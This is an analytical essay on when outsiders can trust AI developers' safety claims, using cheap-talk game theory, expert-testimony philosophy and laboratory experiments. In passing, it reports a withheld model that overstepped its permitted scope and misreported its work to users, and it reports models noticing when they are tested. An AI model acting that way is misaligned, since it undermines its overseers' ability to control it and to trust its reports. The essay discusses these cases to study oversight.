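# When to trust an expert whose interests partly differ from yours, and whether AI developers' safety claims need a right of audit

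## The problem of believing an informed speaker who wants something

People often have to act on the word of someone who knows more than they do and who would gain from a particular response. A patient listens to a surgeon who earns money by operating. An investor reads a forecast from the bank that is selling the shares. Economists study such situations as strategic communication, and philosophers study the related problem of how a layperson can rationally trust an expert. Developers of advanced AI now pose the same problem on a large scale, because they supply much of what outsiders know about the dangers of the systems they sell.

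OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a long safety document for a new AI model published on 17 November 2026, is a recent example of this problem. The blogger thezvi quotes its central passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI judged that the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability on the company's own scale, and the "High" threshold both for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. It said it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet", and it released the model. In effect, OpenAI claimed that Astra has dangerous abilities but is safe enough to use with these safeguards. The company's announcement for customers, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens by advertising better results on professional work than the previous Astra at less than a third of the cost.

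A regulator must now decide whether to step in, a hospital must decide whether to connect the model to its records, and a member of the public must decide whether to press for stricter laws, though none of them ran the tests.

### The basic game

In game theory, this case has a *speaker* (OpenAI) who knows something that the *hearer* (say, the regulator) does not. That fact is called the *state*, and here it is how dangerous the model is with its safeguards switched on. The speaker makes a claim, and the hearer acts on it. How well each side does depends on the state and the action.

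The *bias*, written b, is the gap between the action the speaker wants and the action the hearer would want if equally informed. Suppose a model's safety runs from 0 to 1, and the regulator chooses on the same scale how freely people may use it. A regulator who knew that the model's safety was 0.6 would choose 0.6, but a developer with b = 0.1 would prefer 0.7. Bias in this sense doesn't imply dishonesty, but it does give the speaker a motive to shade the truth. The larger the bias, the less an unbacked statement can convey.

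An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for the speaker and one for the hearer, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The hearer's beliefs must also follow from the speaker's strategy by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. This condition on beliefs matters most for trust. Suppose regulators believed every developer who said a model was safe. A developer who always wants to release would then say so about every model, safe or not, and the regulators' belief would no longer fit how developers behave. Believing every claim therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium with such a developer. A sensible hearer has to ask when this speaker would make the claim, given that the speaker knows how people will take it.

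### What the sentence "it is safe" is worth

Suppose 80 of 100 new models are safe enough to release, and the developer knows which ones. The developer calls all 80 safe. How strongly a hearer can believe that a model called safe really is safe then depends entirely on how many of the other 20 the developer also calls safe.

| Unsafe models the developer calls safe | Times the hearer hears "it is safe" | Hearer's belief that the model is safe, before and after |
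|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 82 | 80% → 97.6% |
| 10 of 20 | 90 | 80% → 88.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 100 | 80% → 80% |

The sentence is the same in every row. From the most selective developer it removes most of the hearer's doubt, and from the developer who says it every time it removes none. In general,

odds after = odds before × P(says "safe" | safe) ÷ P(says "safe" | unsafe).

The prior odds are 80 to 20, or 4. The fraction on the right is 10 in the top row, 2 in the middle and 1 at the bottom. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this fraction the likelihood quotient and uses it to weigh the opinions of experts. He takes what an expert believes as the evidence, but a hearer observes only what an interested speaker says, and bias can make that differ from what the speaker believes.

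The quotient can be near 1 even when the speaker is sincere, if the speaker cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective investors that models may notice when someone is testing them, and that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". So the "informed" speaker may be only partly informed, and a listener who is told "it is safe" cannot tell from those words whether the weakness lies in the speaker's candour or tests.

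Statements against interest are easier to believe. No developer in the table ever calls a safe model unsafe, so a listener could take "it is not safe" as true. OpenAI made a statement of this kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in staying within its permitted scope and in how it reported its work to users, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese version of an AFP report. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI does not belong in the bottom row. It does not establish whether the company belongs in the top row or the middle one, because that depends on how many models OpenAI released even though they fell short, which one cancellation does not show.

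### When trust is justified

Trust in a claim is justified when the hearer's confidence is accurate on average, given how the speaker behaves, and high enough for the action at stake. Accurate on average means that claims the hearer is 89% sure of prove true about 89% of the time, though any one of them may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* similarly distinguishes justified trust, which may go to someone who does not deserve it, from well-grounded trust, which goes to someone who does.

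How confident a hearer must be before relying on a claim depends on the stakes. If relying on a true claim brings a gain G and relying on a false one brings a loss L, relying on the claim is worthwhile only when the hearer's belief that it is true exceeds L ÷ (G + L). When the loss is nine times the gain, this threshold is 90%. The hearer in the top row of the table exceeds it, and the hearer in the middle row falls just short. When the loss is 99 times the gain, the threshold rises to 99%, and even a claim from the most selective of the three developers is not enough. When the loss is only twice the gain, the threshold falls to 67%, and the hearer would go ahead without hearing from the developer. A firm that wants help with its letters and a regulator who worries about engineered pandemics can therefore hear the same claim from the same company, both reason correctly, and act in opposite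 ways.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, the political theorist Hardin (2002) explains what makes a speaker deserve belief. On his account, a patient trusts a surgeon when she believes that he has his own reason to look after her interests in the matter at hand, namely that he wants their relationship to last. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest, because the surgeon's interests include the patient's. This fits the game closely, since an ongoing relationship makes b small.

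The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an objection to Hardin's encapsulated-interest account of trust with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to daydream about. He has an interest in continuing the relationship, yet few people would call him trustworthy. Critics conclude that Hardin has described mere reliability, and that trusting someone means expecting goodwill or moral commitment from them. Reliability, whatever its motive, is enough for a hearer who only wants to know whether a model is safe. But the example also shows a practical weakness in encapsulated interest. The employer looks after the women only as far as he must to keep them, and their deeper interests are not part of his own. By the same logic, a company that values its customers has a reason to care about the faults they notice, but it needs some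 other reason to care about harm to people who were never its customers.

Goldman starts from the hearer's ignorance. He asks whether novices, while remaining novices, can make justified judgements about which of two rival experts to believe. Much of what experts say is *esoteric*, meaning that a novice cannot judge its truth, so the novice has to look for indirect signs. Goldman lists five:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other;
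- the agreement of further experts;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman uses the likelihood quotient to show that a second expert adds nothing if he is equally likely to echo the first whether the first is right or wrong. A consultant who only repeats a developer's system card therefore adds no evidence that its claims are true.

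A study of published research on new cancer drugs found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If both groups of drugs were equally good and the nonprofit verdicts were right, the company-sponsored studies failed to give an unfavourable verdict on 33 of every 38 poor drugs. In those studies, a good drug would be only about 1.15 times as likely as a poor one to avoid an unfavourable verdict. The true ratio could well be higher, because the assumption that the drugs were equally good is doubtful. Companies may choose to sponsor trials of their most promising products.

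Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess now can later become easy for anyone to check. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse for a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the right town will be able to see whether it happens. Track records are less useful for checking claims about catastrophic risk. If a developer puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand and the true chance is one in fifty, a few years without a disaster are likely under either figure, so they do little to show that the developer is wrong.

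### Where a developer's interests meet the public's, and where they part

Nobody has estimated b for an AI developer. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company prepares before it sells shares to the public, gives some idea of the sources of b. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves, so the length of the list proves little. Anthropic's 2026 statements to investors about its revenue and costs are more useful.

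AI developers and the public both have reason to want to prevent accidents and other harm from AI. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that a serious incident involving any developer's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Anthropic also said that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Safety also matters for keeping customers. Anthropic wrote that "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, and it depends on customers who could leave if they lost confidence in its models. Two customers supplied almost a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long contracts, according to the Swedish report Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och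 krav på nya modeller*.

But developers can also lose customers to a better model, not just after an accident. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It called safety work "resource-intensive", with uncertain returns, and said that it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. Further testing delays income, and the pressure to release grows when rivals do not wait. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as an admission that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI research, and that it will not slow down alone.

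On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the improvement of AI models. Ten days later, the company released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic explained that the call concerned future models able to fully automate AI research, not the models of the day. The distinction is coherent, but a company with a product ready to ship would also want to draw it, and a listener cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the reasoning or the commercial interest came first.

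Developers' interests differ most from the public's over harm that falls on others. Anthropic conceded that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so it has no financial reason to give full weight to damage beyond that amount, which falls on people outside the company. The bias, b, therefore varies from claim to claim, even for a single developer. It is probably small for a model deleting a customer's files, because the customer notices and complains. It could be very large for an unlikely disaster with millions of victims. Many people at these companies plainly care about such disasters for moral reasons, which would reduce the difference in interests, but outsiders cannot observe by how much.

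### Three kinds of safety claim

Developers make most of their safety claims in three types of document. A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. A *risk report* gives the developer's overall judgement of the danger from its models and the reasoning behind it. A *safety framework* is a standing policy on which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and which safeguards it will put in place before release. One document can contain very different kinds of claim, and the kind of claim matters more to a hearer than the type of document it appears in.

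**Checkable facts** are claims that someone with the right access could settle. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that misbehaviour such as deception was low in its automated tests and similar to the level in an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Anyone with both models and the tests could check this by rerunning the tests, but few outsiders have either. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also notes that system cards can give scant detail on how developers reached their results. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected a mistake in the Mythos 5 card that readers could not have caught from the card alone. The card had described a change to how one test was graded, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet include that change.

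**Judgements of overall risk** combine many facts and some guesses. No single measurement settles them, and two competent people can disagree about the same tests. One example is Anthropic's rating of alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The same June correction changed the rating in the card's summary from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeated "very low" for the public version of Mythos 5. In its card for a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic moved the risk of catastrophic harm back up to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. That revision ran against the company's commercial interest, which is some evidence that the rating responds to events. But an outsider cannot tell from the published words how much more dangerous "low" is than "very low".

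**Promises about conduct** concern what the speaker will do, so nobody can check them when they are made. The speaker can also change a promise later instead of breaking it. In its first safety framework, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the framework then in force lacked some of what the company had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current version did define the capability thresholds for level four. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was nearing a threshold, and the current version did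 not include them.

A larger promise followed on 29 September 2026, when President Trump presented a document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. NPR reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The steps are voluntary, so they fall short of an audit right, which is a legal or contractual power to inspect that the developer cannot veto.

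## How much unbacked statements can convey

An outsider who has no right to audit a developer often has only the developer's word to rely on. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the hearer cannot check it. Hearers can still learn something from cheap talk, because a speaker whose interests are close to theirs gains little from exaggerating wildly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of how much they can learn.

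In the simplest version, the state t is again a model's safety, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The regulator chooses a, the freedom of use she allows, and loses (a − t)², so she wants a to equal t. The developer loses (a − t − b)², so it wants a to equal t + b. Because the errors are squared, one large error is worse than several small ones of the same total size. Both sides know b, but only the developer knows t.

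### Why the speaker cannot be exact

Suppose b is 0.05 and the regulator believes every number the developer announces. A developer whose model has a safety of 0.60 then announces 0.65. A regulator who expects this subtracts 0.05 from every announcement, so the developer announces 0.70, and the regulator has to subtract more. No rule for turning announcements back into exact states is stable, however small b is.

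Rough claims can be credible when exact ones would not be. Suppose the developer can only call a model "dangerous" or "safe", and the regulator responds very differently to the two words. A developer with a dangerous model would like a little more freedom than the regulator would grant. But calling the model "safe" would bring much more freedom than that, perhaps more than the developer thinks wise, so it admits the danger. Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium has this form, in which the range of states divides into a limited number of intervals and the speaker in effect reveals only which interval contains the state. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and repaired mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

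### Where the cut-offs fall

In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) finds the boundaries between the intervals by working out each side's best response. The boundaries are t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, starting at 0 and ending at 1.

If the regulator learns only that the state lies between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ, every value in between is equally likely, so her best action is the midpoint, (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ) ÷ 2.

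Now take a developer whose model sits exactly on the boundary tᵢ. It must be indifferent between the claim for the interval below and the claim for the interval above. If it preferred the upper claim, developers with slightly less safe models would prefer it too, and the boundary would have to be lower. The developer's loss depends only on how far the action is from its ideal, tᵢ + b. That ideal must therefore lie halfway between the regulator's two responses:

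tᵢ + b = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ) ÷ 2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁) ÷ 2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, the lowest of length L, the lengths run L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on, and together they must fill the range from 0 to 1:

N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. This means b must be below 1/4 for two intervals, 1/12 for three, and 1/24 for four. A ten-grade safety scale would need b to be below 1/180, so the developer's preferred action would have to differ from the regulator's by less than 0.56% of the whole range.

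The choice of words doesn't matter. Dean remarks that the speaker could use the names of football teams, as long as both sides know which team stands for which interval.

### Worked examples

The natural measure of what talk achieves is the regulator's average squared error, or error variance. The squared distance from the midpoint of an interval of length ℓ averages ℓ² ÷ 12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the error variance is one twelfth of the sum of the cubed interval lengths. A regulator who hears nothing chooses 0.5 and has an error variance of 1/12, or about 0.083.

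When b = 0.05, three intervals fit because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four do not because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6) ÷ 3, or 0.133, and the others have lengths 0.333 and 0.533. The cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467, and the regulator's three responses are 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. A developer at the upper cut-off would like an action of 0.517, which is halfway between 0.300 and 0.733. The error variance falls to 0.016, so talk removes about four fifths of the regulator's uncertainty.

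With b = 0.2, only two intervals fit, a lower one of length 0.1 and an upper one of length 0.9. The error variance is 0.061, so talk removes just over a quarter of the uncertainty.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cut-offs | Regulator's responses | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05, 0.55 | 0.061 |
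| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |

When b is 0.25 or higher, the regulator learns nothing. The messages have no connection with the state and the hearer ignores them, which game theorists call *babbling*. A bias of 0.25 is not an extreme conflict, since both sides still want more freedom for safer models and would agree that a model at 0.9 deserves far more than a model at 0.1.

The developer suffers from this too. Its average loss is the regulator's error variance plus b². At b = 0.2 that is 0.101, but it would be only 0.04 if the regulator knew the truth. The extra 0.061 arises because the regulator can't rely on the developer's word. Before it knows its test results, a biased developer would therefore expect to gain from any arrangement that forced it to be truthful. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, adds that for any fixed number of intervals, both sides do worse as b grows.

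### Precise admissions and vague assurances

The intervals get longer in the direction the speaker wants to push the hearer. At b = 0.05, the claim that a model belongs to the most dangerous group places it within a band 0.133 wide, while the most favourable claim leaves a band covering more than half the scale. At b = 0.2, the developer can credibly say only whether its model is among the worst tenth. Saying that it is moves the regulator's estimate from 0.5 to 0.05, and saying that it isn't moves her estimate to 0.55.

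So a hearer can take an admission of danger as fairly exact, but should treat a strong assurance as covering a wide range of cases. OpenAI's statements in late 2026 fit this pattern. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it named particular faults, but its phrase for the next model, "our strongest safeguards yet", could describe safeguards of almost any quality. Two assurances in the top interval also mean the same thing, whatever their wording. The difference between Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" risk might therefore convey nothing if the ratings were pure cheap talk, but they are not quite that, because Anthropic publishes test results alongside them.

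The result that the speaker withholds detail depends on the speaker knowing the state without using any resources to learn it. In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, Pei (2015) instead lets the speaker choose how finely to investigate, which takes resources, while the hearer cannot see how much the speaker investigated. He finds that the speaker then passes on everything it has learned, because it would not have spent resources on information it meant to withhold. Any vagueness in the report now comes from how coarsely the speaker investigated.

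Pei also finds that if information is expensive enough, the order of the intervals reverses, and an upwardly biased speaker is more precise about high states than about low ones. In his model, dividing the range into even intervals costs more than dividing it into uneven ones. If the top interval is the short one, the speaker would like to extend it downwards to get the higher action more often, but that would make the intervals more even and the research more expensive. With b = 0.05, and when splitting the range into two halves costs three quarters of a parameter c, the usual order is possible for c below 0.067 and the reversed order for c between 0.1 and 0.167.

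This may not fully apply to AI developers. Pei assumes that the speaker has no other use for the information, but a developer needs many of its test results to build the product. The usual pattern should hold for dangers that show up in ordinary engineering. It is less likely to hold for dangers that only expensive, special-purpose tests would reveal, because a developer may decide not to look very hard for them and then honestly report everything it knows.

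### Why talk might convey less than this, or more

The figures in the table are upper limits, because less informative equilibria also exist. Babbling, in which statements convey nothing, is an equilibrium at every level of bias, even when the two sides want the same thing. The developer has no reason to make statements informative if the regulator ignores them, and the regulator is right to ignore uninformative statements. At b = 0.05 there are three equilibria: babbling, one with two intervals and one with three. The regulator cannot tell from the definition of equilibrium which of them she is in.

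Sobel and Crawford favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals, because both sides prefer it before the speaker learns the state. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, consider this a weak argument, since the speaker's preference can change once it knows the state. At b = 0.2, for example, a developer whose model has a safety of 0.3 wants an action of 0.5. It would therefore prefer the babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all statements and chooses 0.5.

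Chen and colleagues themselves start from the developer with the worst possible model, at t = 0, and ask whether it would do better by revealing this fact, if it could. An equilibrium passes their "no incentive to separate" test if the answer is no. At b = 0.05 this developer wants an action of 0.05. Revealing its model's quality would bring an action of 0, a loss of 0.0025. Under babbling the action is 0.5 and the loss 0.2025, so the developer would much rather reveal. With two intervals the action is 0.2 and the loss 0.0225, which is still worse than revealing. With three intervals the action is 0.067 and the loss only 0.0003, so the developer has no reason to reveal. Only this equilibrium, the most informative one, passes the test. Chen and colleagues show that only the most informative equilibrium passes for every b in the uniform-quadratic case.

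One reason to require an equilibrium to pass this test is that a speaker can often prove that things are no better than they are. A developer with a very dangerous model could demonstrate the danger, and it would do so in any equilibrium where it preferred to be exposed, so that equilibrium would not hold. Chen and colleagues also change the game slightly, either by making lying reduce the speaker's payoff by a very small amount or by adding a few speakers who are always honest and a few hearers who always believe. As these changes shrink towards nothing, the equilibria that remain pass the test, provided that speakers with higher states never send lower messages.

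Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They assume that both sides share an ordering of messages, so that "very safe" never means something worse than "safe". If each side then keeps adjusting to the other's last strategy, play converges on the most informative equilibrium. Speakers who want to push the hearer's response upwards end up using only the highest-ranked messages. Inflated language can therefore still be informative, as long as the hearer knows how much speakers inflate in that setting.

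These arguments make it reasonable to use the most informative equilibrium as a benchmark, but they don't show that people will reach it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of the experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) doubt that speakers and hearers have an obvious way to settle on the same intervals. Real speakers don't state exact intervals, such as 0.133 to 0.467, when they describe a model.

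The limit on N also applies only to a single, direct message. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that an unreliable channel can carry more information than a reliable one. The basic idea comes from an example by the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which the speaker sends a carrier pigeon in only one of two possible states of the world, and the pigeon arrives half the time. When no pigeon comes, the hearer cannot tell whether it got lost or never left, so she reacts less strongly, which can make the speaker willing to use the pigeon honestly.

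The same thing happens in the interval model. If some admissions of danger are stray messages sent regardless of the true state, the regulator responds to an admission less harshly, and more developers are willing to make one. Impartial mediators or several rounds of conversation can also improve on a single message. But each of these devices needs careful design, and none reveals the full truth.

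### Letting the speaker decide

A hearer who can extract so little might consider handing the decision over. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares listening to an informed party with letting that party choose. In the uniform-quadratic case the comparison is simple. A developer that decides for itself always chooses t + b, so the regulator's squared error is always b². If she listens instead, her error variance in an equilibrium with N intervals is

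1 ÷ (12N²) + b²(N² − 1) ÷ 3.

With two or more intervals, the second term is at least b², which is the loss from delegation. Delegation is therefore better than listening whenever talk conveys any information. At b = 0.05, the loss is 0.0025 with delegation and 0.016 with listening; at b = 0.2, it is 0.04 and 0.061. Delegation is also better than ignoring the developer until b reaches about 0.29. Listening keeps the regulator's decision from being shifted by b, but it wastes information because she acts on a coarse summary.

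Dessein shows in general that delegation is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the hearer's uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the hearer worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Both results are serious arguments for leaving many release decisions to developers, who know far more about their models than any ministry does.

The case for delegation is much weaker for rare and very large harms. A squared loss treats equal errors towards permissiveness and strictness as equally bad, but under delegation every error is towards permissiveness. Suppose the regulator's loss from being too permissive is nine times her loss from being too strict by the same amount. At b = 0.2, her loss under delegation is then 9 × 0.04, or 0.36. If she ignores the developer and sets a strict rule of a = 0.25, her average loss is about 0.19. Ignoring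 the developer becomes better than delegating once the ratio passes about 3.6. At b = 0.05, the ratio would have to pass about 110. That is a very high ratio for a faulty office assistant, but not for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. An earlier version of the argument, Dessein (2000), noted that the benefit of delegation varies with the hearer's aversion to risk.

The comparison also assumes that b is the same in every state, but a developer's interests probably differ most from the public's over the largest disasters.

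Delegation also affects what the expert learns. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with the power to decide learns which action is best for himself and takes it, while one who must persuade a decision-maker can have reason to gather information that is equally useful to them both. A developer that must convince a regulator may therefore run tests that it would skip if it could decide for itself.

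### What people do in experiments

Economists can rarely test these predictions on real advisers, because nobody can observe what the adviser knew or wanted. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets both. For *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) recruited students, mostly undergraduates, at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer showed the speaker a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The speaker sent a message about it, and the hearer chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The hearer earned most by matching the true number, while the speaker earned most if the hearer chose the true number plus d, a gap both players knew. No two people were paired more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

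Cai and Wang chose four values of d so that the most informative equilibrium would range from complete truth to babbling. Complete truth is possible at d = 0.5 because the numbers are two apart, and claiming the next number up would overshoot what the speaker wants.

| Gap d | Most informative equilibrium | Correlation of number and message: predicted, actual | Correlation of number and action: predicted, actual | Hearer's average points: predicted, actual |
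|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | every number revealed | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.88 | 110.0, 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 1 and 3 against 5, 7 and 9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.83 | 95.4, 93.5 |
| 2 | 1 against the rest | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.62 | 87.4, 83.7 |
| 4 | babbling | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.21 | 71.6, 65.8 |

The results matched the central prediction that less information gets through when the two sides' interests are further apart. But at every gap above 0.5, speakers revealed more than any equilibrium allows, which economists call *overcommunication*. At d = 4, their messages should have conveyed no information, yet when a speaker sent "1", the number was 1 in 61% of cases.

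The hearers did not benefit from this honesty. At d = 4, a hearer who chose 5 every time, without reading the messages, would have expected 71.6 points. The actual hearers averaged 65.8, about six fewer, because they trusted the messages too much. Speakers sent "9" in 332 of 580 rounds, and the true number behind it averaged 6.0, but hearers responded with an average of 6.6. Cai and Wang's counts of the numbers behind each message imply that the best response to every message, chosen with hindsight, would have earned about 77 points. The extra honesty was therefore worth roughly six points to a hearer who knew how these speakers talked.

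Hearers did not do better with experience. In one group that played 31 rounds at d = 4, they averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six. The size of the penalties may matter more. In two other sessions, which penalized large errors less, hearers facing the same gap earned about as much as they would have by ignoring the messages. Those sessions also differed in other ways, including how speakers could phrase a vague message, but the comparison suggests that misplaced trust does the most harm when large errors carry disproportionate penalties.

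*Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tests whether people behave differently when they can write what they like. Minozzi and Woon thought number-only messages might produce overcommunication artificially, since a speaker who must name a number cannot easily be vague. They had 74 participants play 30 rounds each, with a hidden number between −100 and 100. Some speakers sent a number, and others typed into an open text box. In half the rounds the gap was 40 (b = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the best equilibrium has its cut-off at −80, a tenth of the way up the range. In the other half the gap was 80 (b = 0.4), and babbling is the only equilibrium.

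Free text made overcommunication stronger. The correlation between the hidden number and the hearer's choice was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. In the model, speakers name an interval, but only 4% of the typed messages did so, while 72% gave a precise figure. Precise figures were somewhat more common when the hidden number was high, so exact wording doesn't show that an assurance is exact.

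At the larger gap, free text mostly benefited the speakers. They earned about $1.16 more per paid round than speakers who could send only numbers, while hearers earned a statistically negligible $0.14 more. A hearer who always chose 0 would have missed the hidden number by 50 on average. Minozzi and Woon estimate that hearers actually missed by about 50 with numbers and 47 with text, so listening barely helped. Hearers did better at the smaller gap, where they missed by about 37 with numbers and 30 with text, compared with an average of 41 in the best equilibrium. The rounds with the smaller gap always came second, so practice may explain part of that improvement.

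### Whether a hearer can count on extra honesty

People may overcommunicate because they dislike lying or care about the person they would mislead, in which case their honesty might carry over to other settings. Alternatively, they may not think through the game as far as an equilibrium requires. Cai and Wang could classify about three quarters of their participants by how many steps ahead they reasoned. The simplest speakers told the truth, and the simplest hearers believed what they were told. Somewhat shrewder speakers claimed the number they wanted the hearer to choose, and shrewder hearers subtracted the difference between the speaker's preferred number and their own.

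Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Each participant played two games against other people and also reported private information in a task with no opponent, where only a dislike of lying could keep them honest. In the games, participants decided in pairs and had to explain their reasoning to their partner, so the experimenters could see what they expected their opponents to do. Participants also knew whether each round would count towards their opponent's pay, so a speaker who cared about the opponent had reason to be more truthful in the rounds that did.

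Most of the truthful speakers were doing what served them best, given what they believed about the hearer. People's honesty in the task without an opponent was a poor predictor of their honesty in the games, and concern for the other player made no detectable difference. Lafky and colleagues conclude that limited strategic reasoning is the main cause. They also cite an experiment by the economist Matthias Sutter in which many speakers told the truth because they expected hearers to disbelieve it. Minozzi and Woon lean toward the same conclusion, arguing that a real aversion to lying should not depend on whether people type words or pick numbers. That argument is less conclusive, since lying in a full sentence may well feel worse than lying with a slider.

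This is a reason to doubt that companies will be equally forthcoming. A student who has just learned the rules may not see how to exploit a trusting hearer, whereas a large developer has lawyers and communications staff who study how regulators and customers will read a sentence. On the other hand, many employees have to agree on a system card, and some of them would object to a falsehood or resign over it. Laboratory games played by students for a few dollars don't show which effect is stronger. Companies also face penalties for false statements, but statements subject to penalties are no longer unbacked.

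A regulator can reasonably expect some more candour than an equilibrium allows, but she should not let a decision about severe harm depend on it. The hearers in Los Angeles would have needed a record of the facts behind each message to benefit from the speakers' honesty. Almost no such record exists for a developer's statements about catastrophic risk.

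## Speakers who always want the same verdict, or whose motives are unknown

In the interval model, a developer has some reason to admit that its AI system is dangerous, because it wants only a little more freedom for a dangerous system than the regulator would grant. But many decisions about AI have only two options, such as whether or not to put a system on sale, and a company that has spent billions building one may want to release it whatever its tests showed.

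### A yes-or-no release game

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. A model is either safe or dangerous, and only the developer knows which. The developer says "safe" or "unsafe", and the regulator then allows or blocks the release. A release earns the developer G. If the model is dangerous, a release also causes harm H with probability π, and the developer bears a share λ of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers or staff guilt.

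Suppose the regulator takes the developer at its word. A developer with a dangerous model earns nothing by saying "unsafe". By saying "safe", it earns G and expects to lose λπH. Honesty is therefore in its interest only if

λπH ≥ G.

Let G be 2, H be 100 and π be 1, so that a dangerous model is certain to cause harm. A developer that bears 1% of the harm would gain 2 and lose 1 by releasing a dangerous model, so it calls every model safe and its claim is uninformative. A developer that bears 5% would lose 5 to gain 2, so it admits the danger, and the regulator can believe it whether it calls a model safe or dangerous. The dividing line is a share of 2%, because the harm is fifty times the gain. A developer could therefore disregard almost 98% of the harm and still be honest.

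Worthless claims also hurt developers with safe models. If 80 of 100 models are safe and developers call all 100 safe, the regulator still gives each model an 80% chance of being safe. If she needs 90% confidence, she blocks all 100, including the 80 safe ones. If she needs only 70%, she allows all 100, including the 20 dangerous ones.

A firm cannot lose more than it owns, which limits the effect of raising λ. If the firm is worth W, the condition for honesty becomes π × (the smaller of λH and W) ≥ G. Suppose the possible harm is now 10,000 but its probability is only 1%, so the expected harm is still 100. A 5% share of the harm would be 500, but a firm worth 50 can lose only 50. It therefore expects to lose 0.5 from a release that earns it 2, and it says "safe". The firm would need to be worth at least G ÷ π, or 200, to have a reason to tell the truth.

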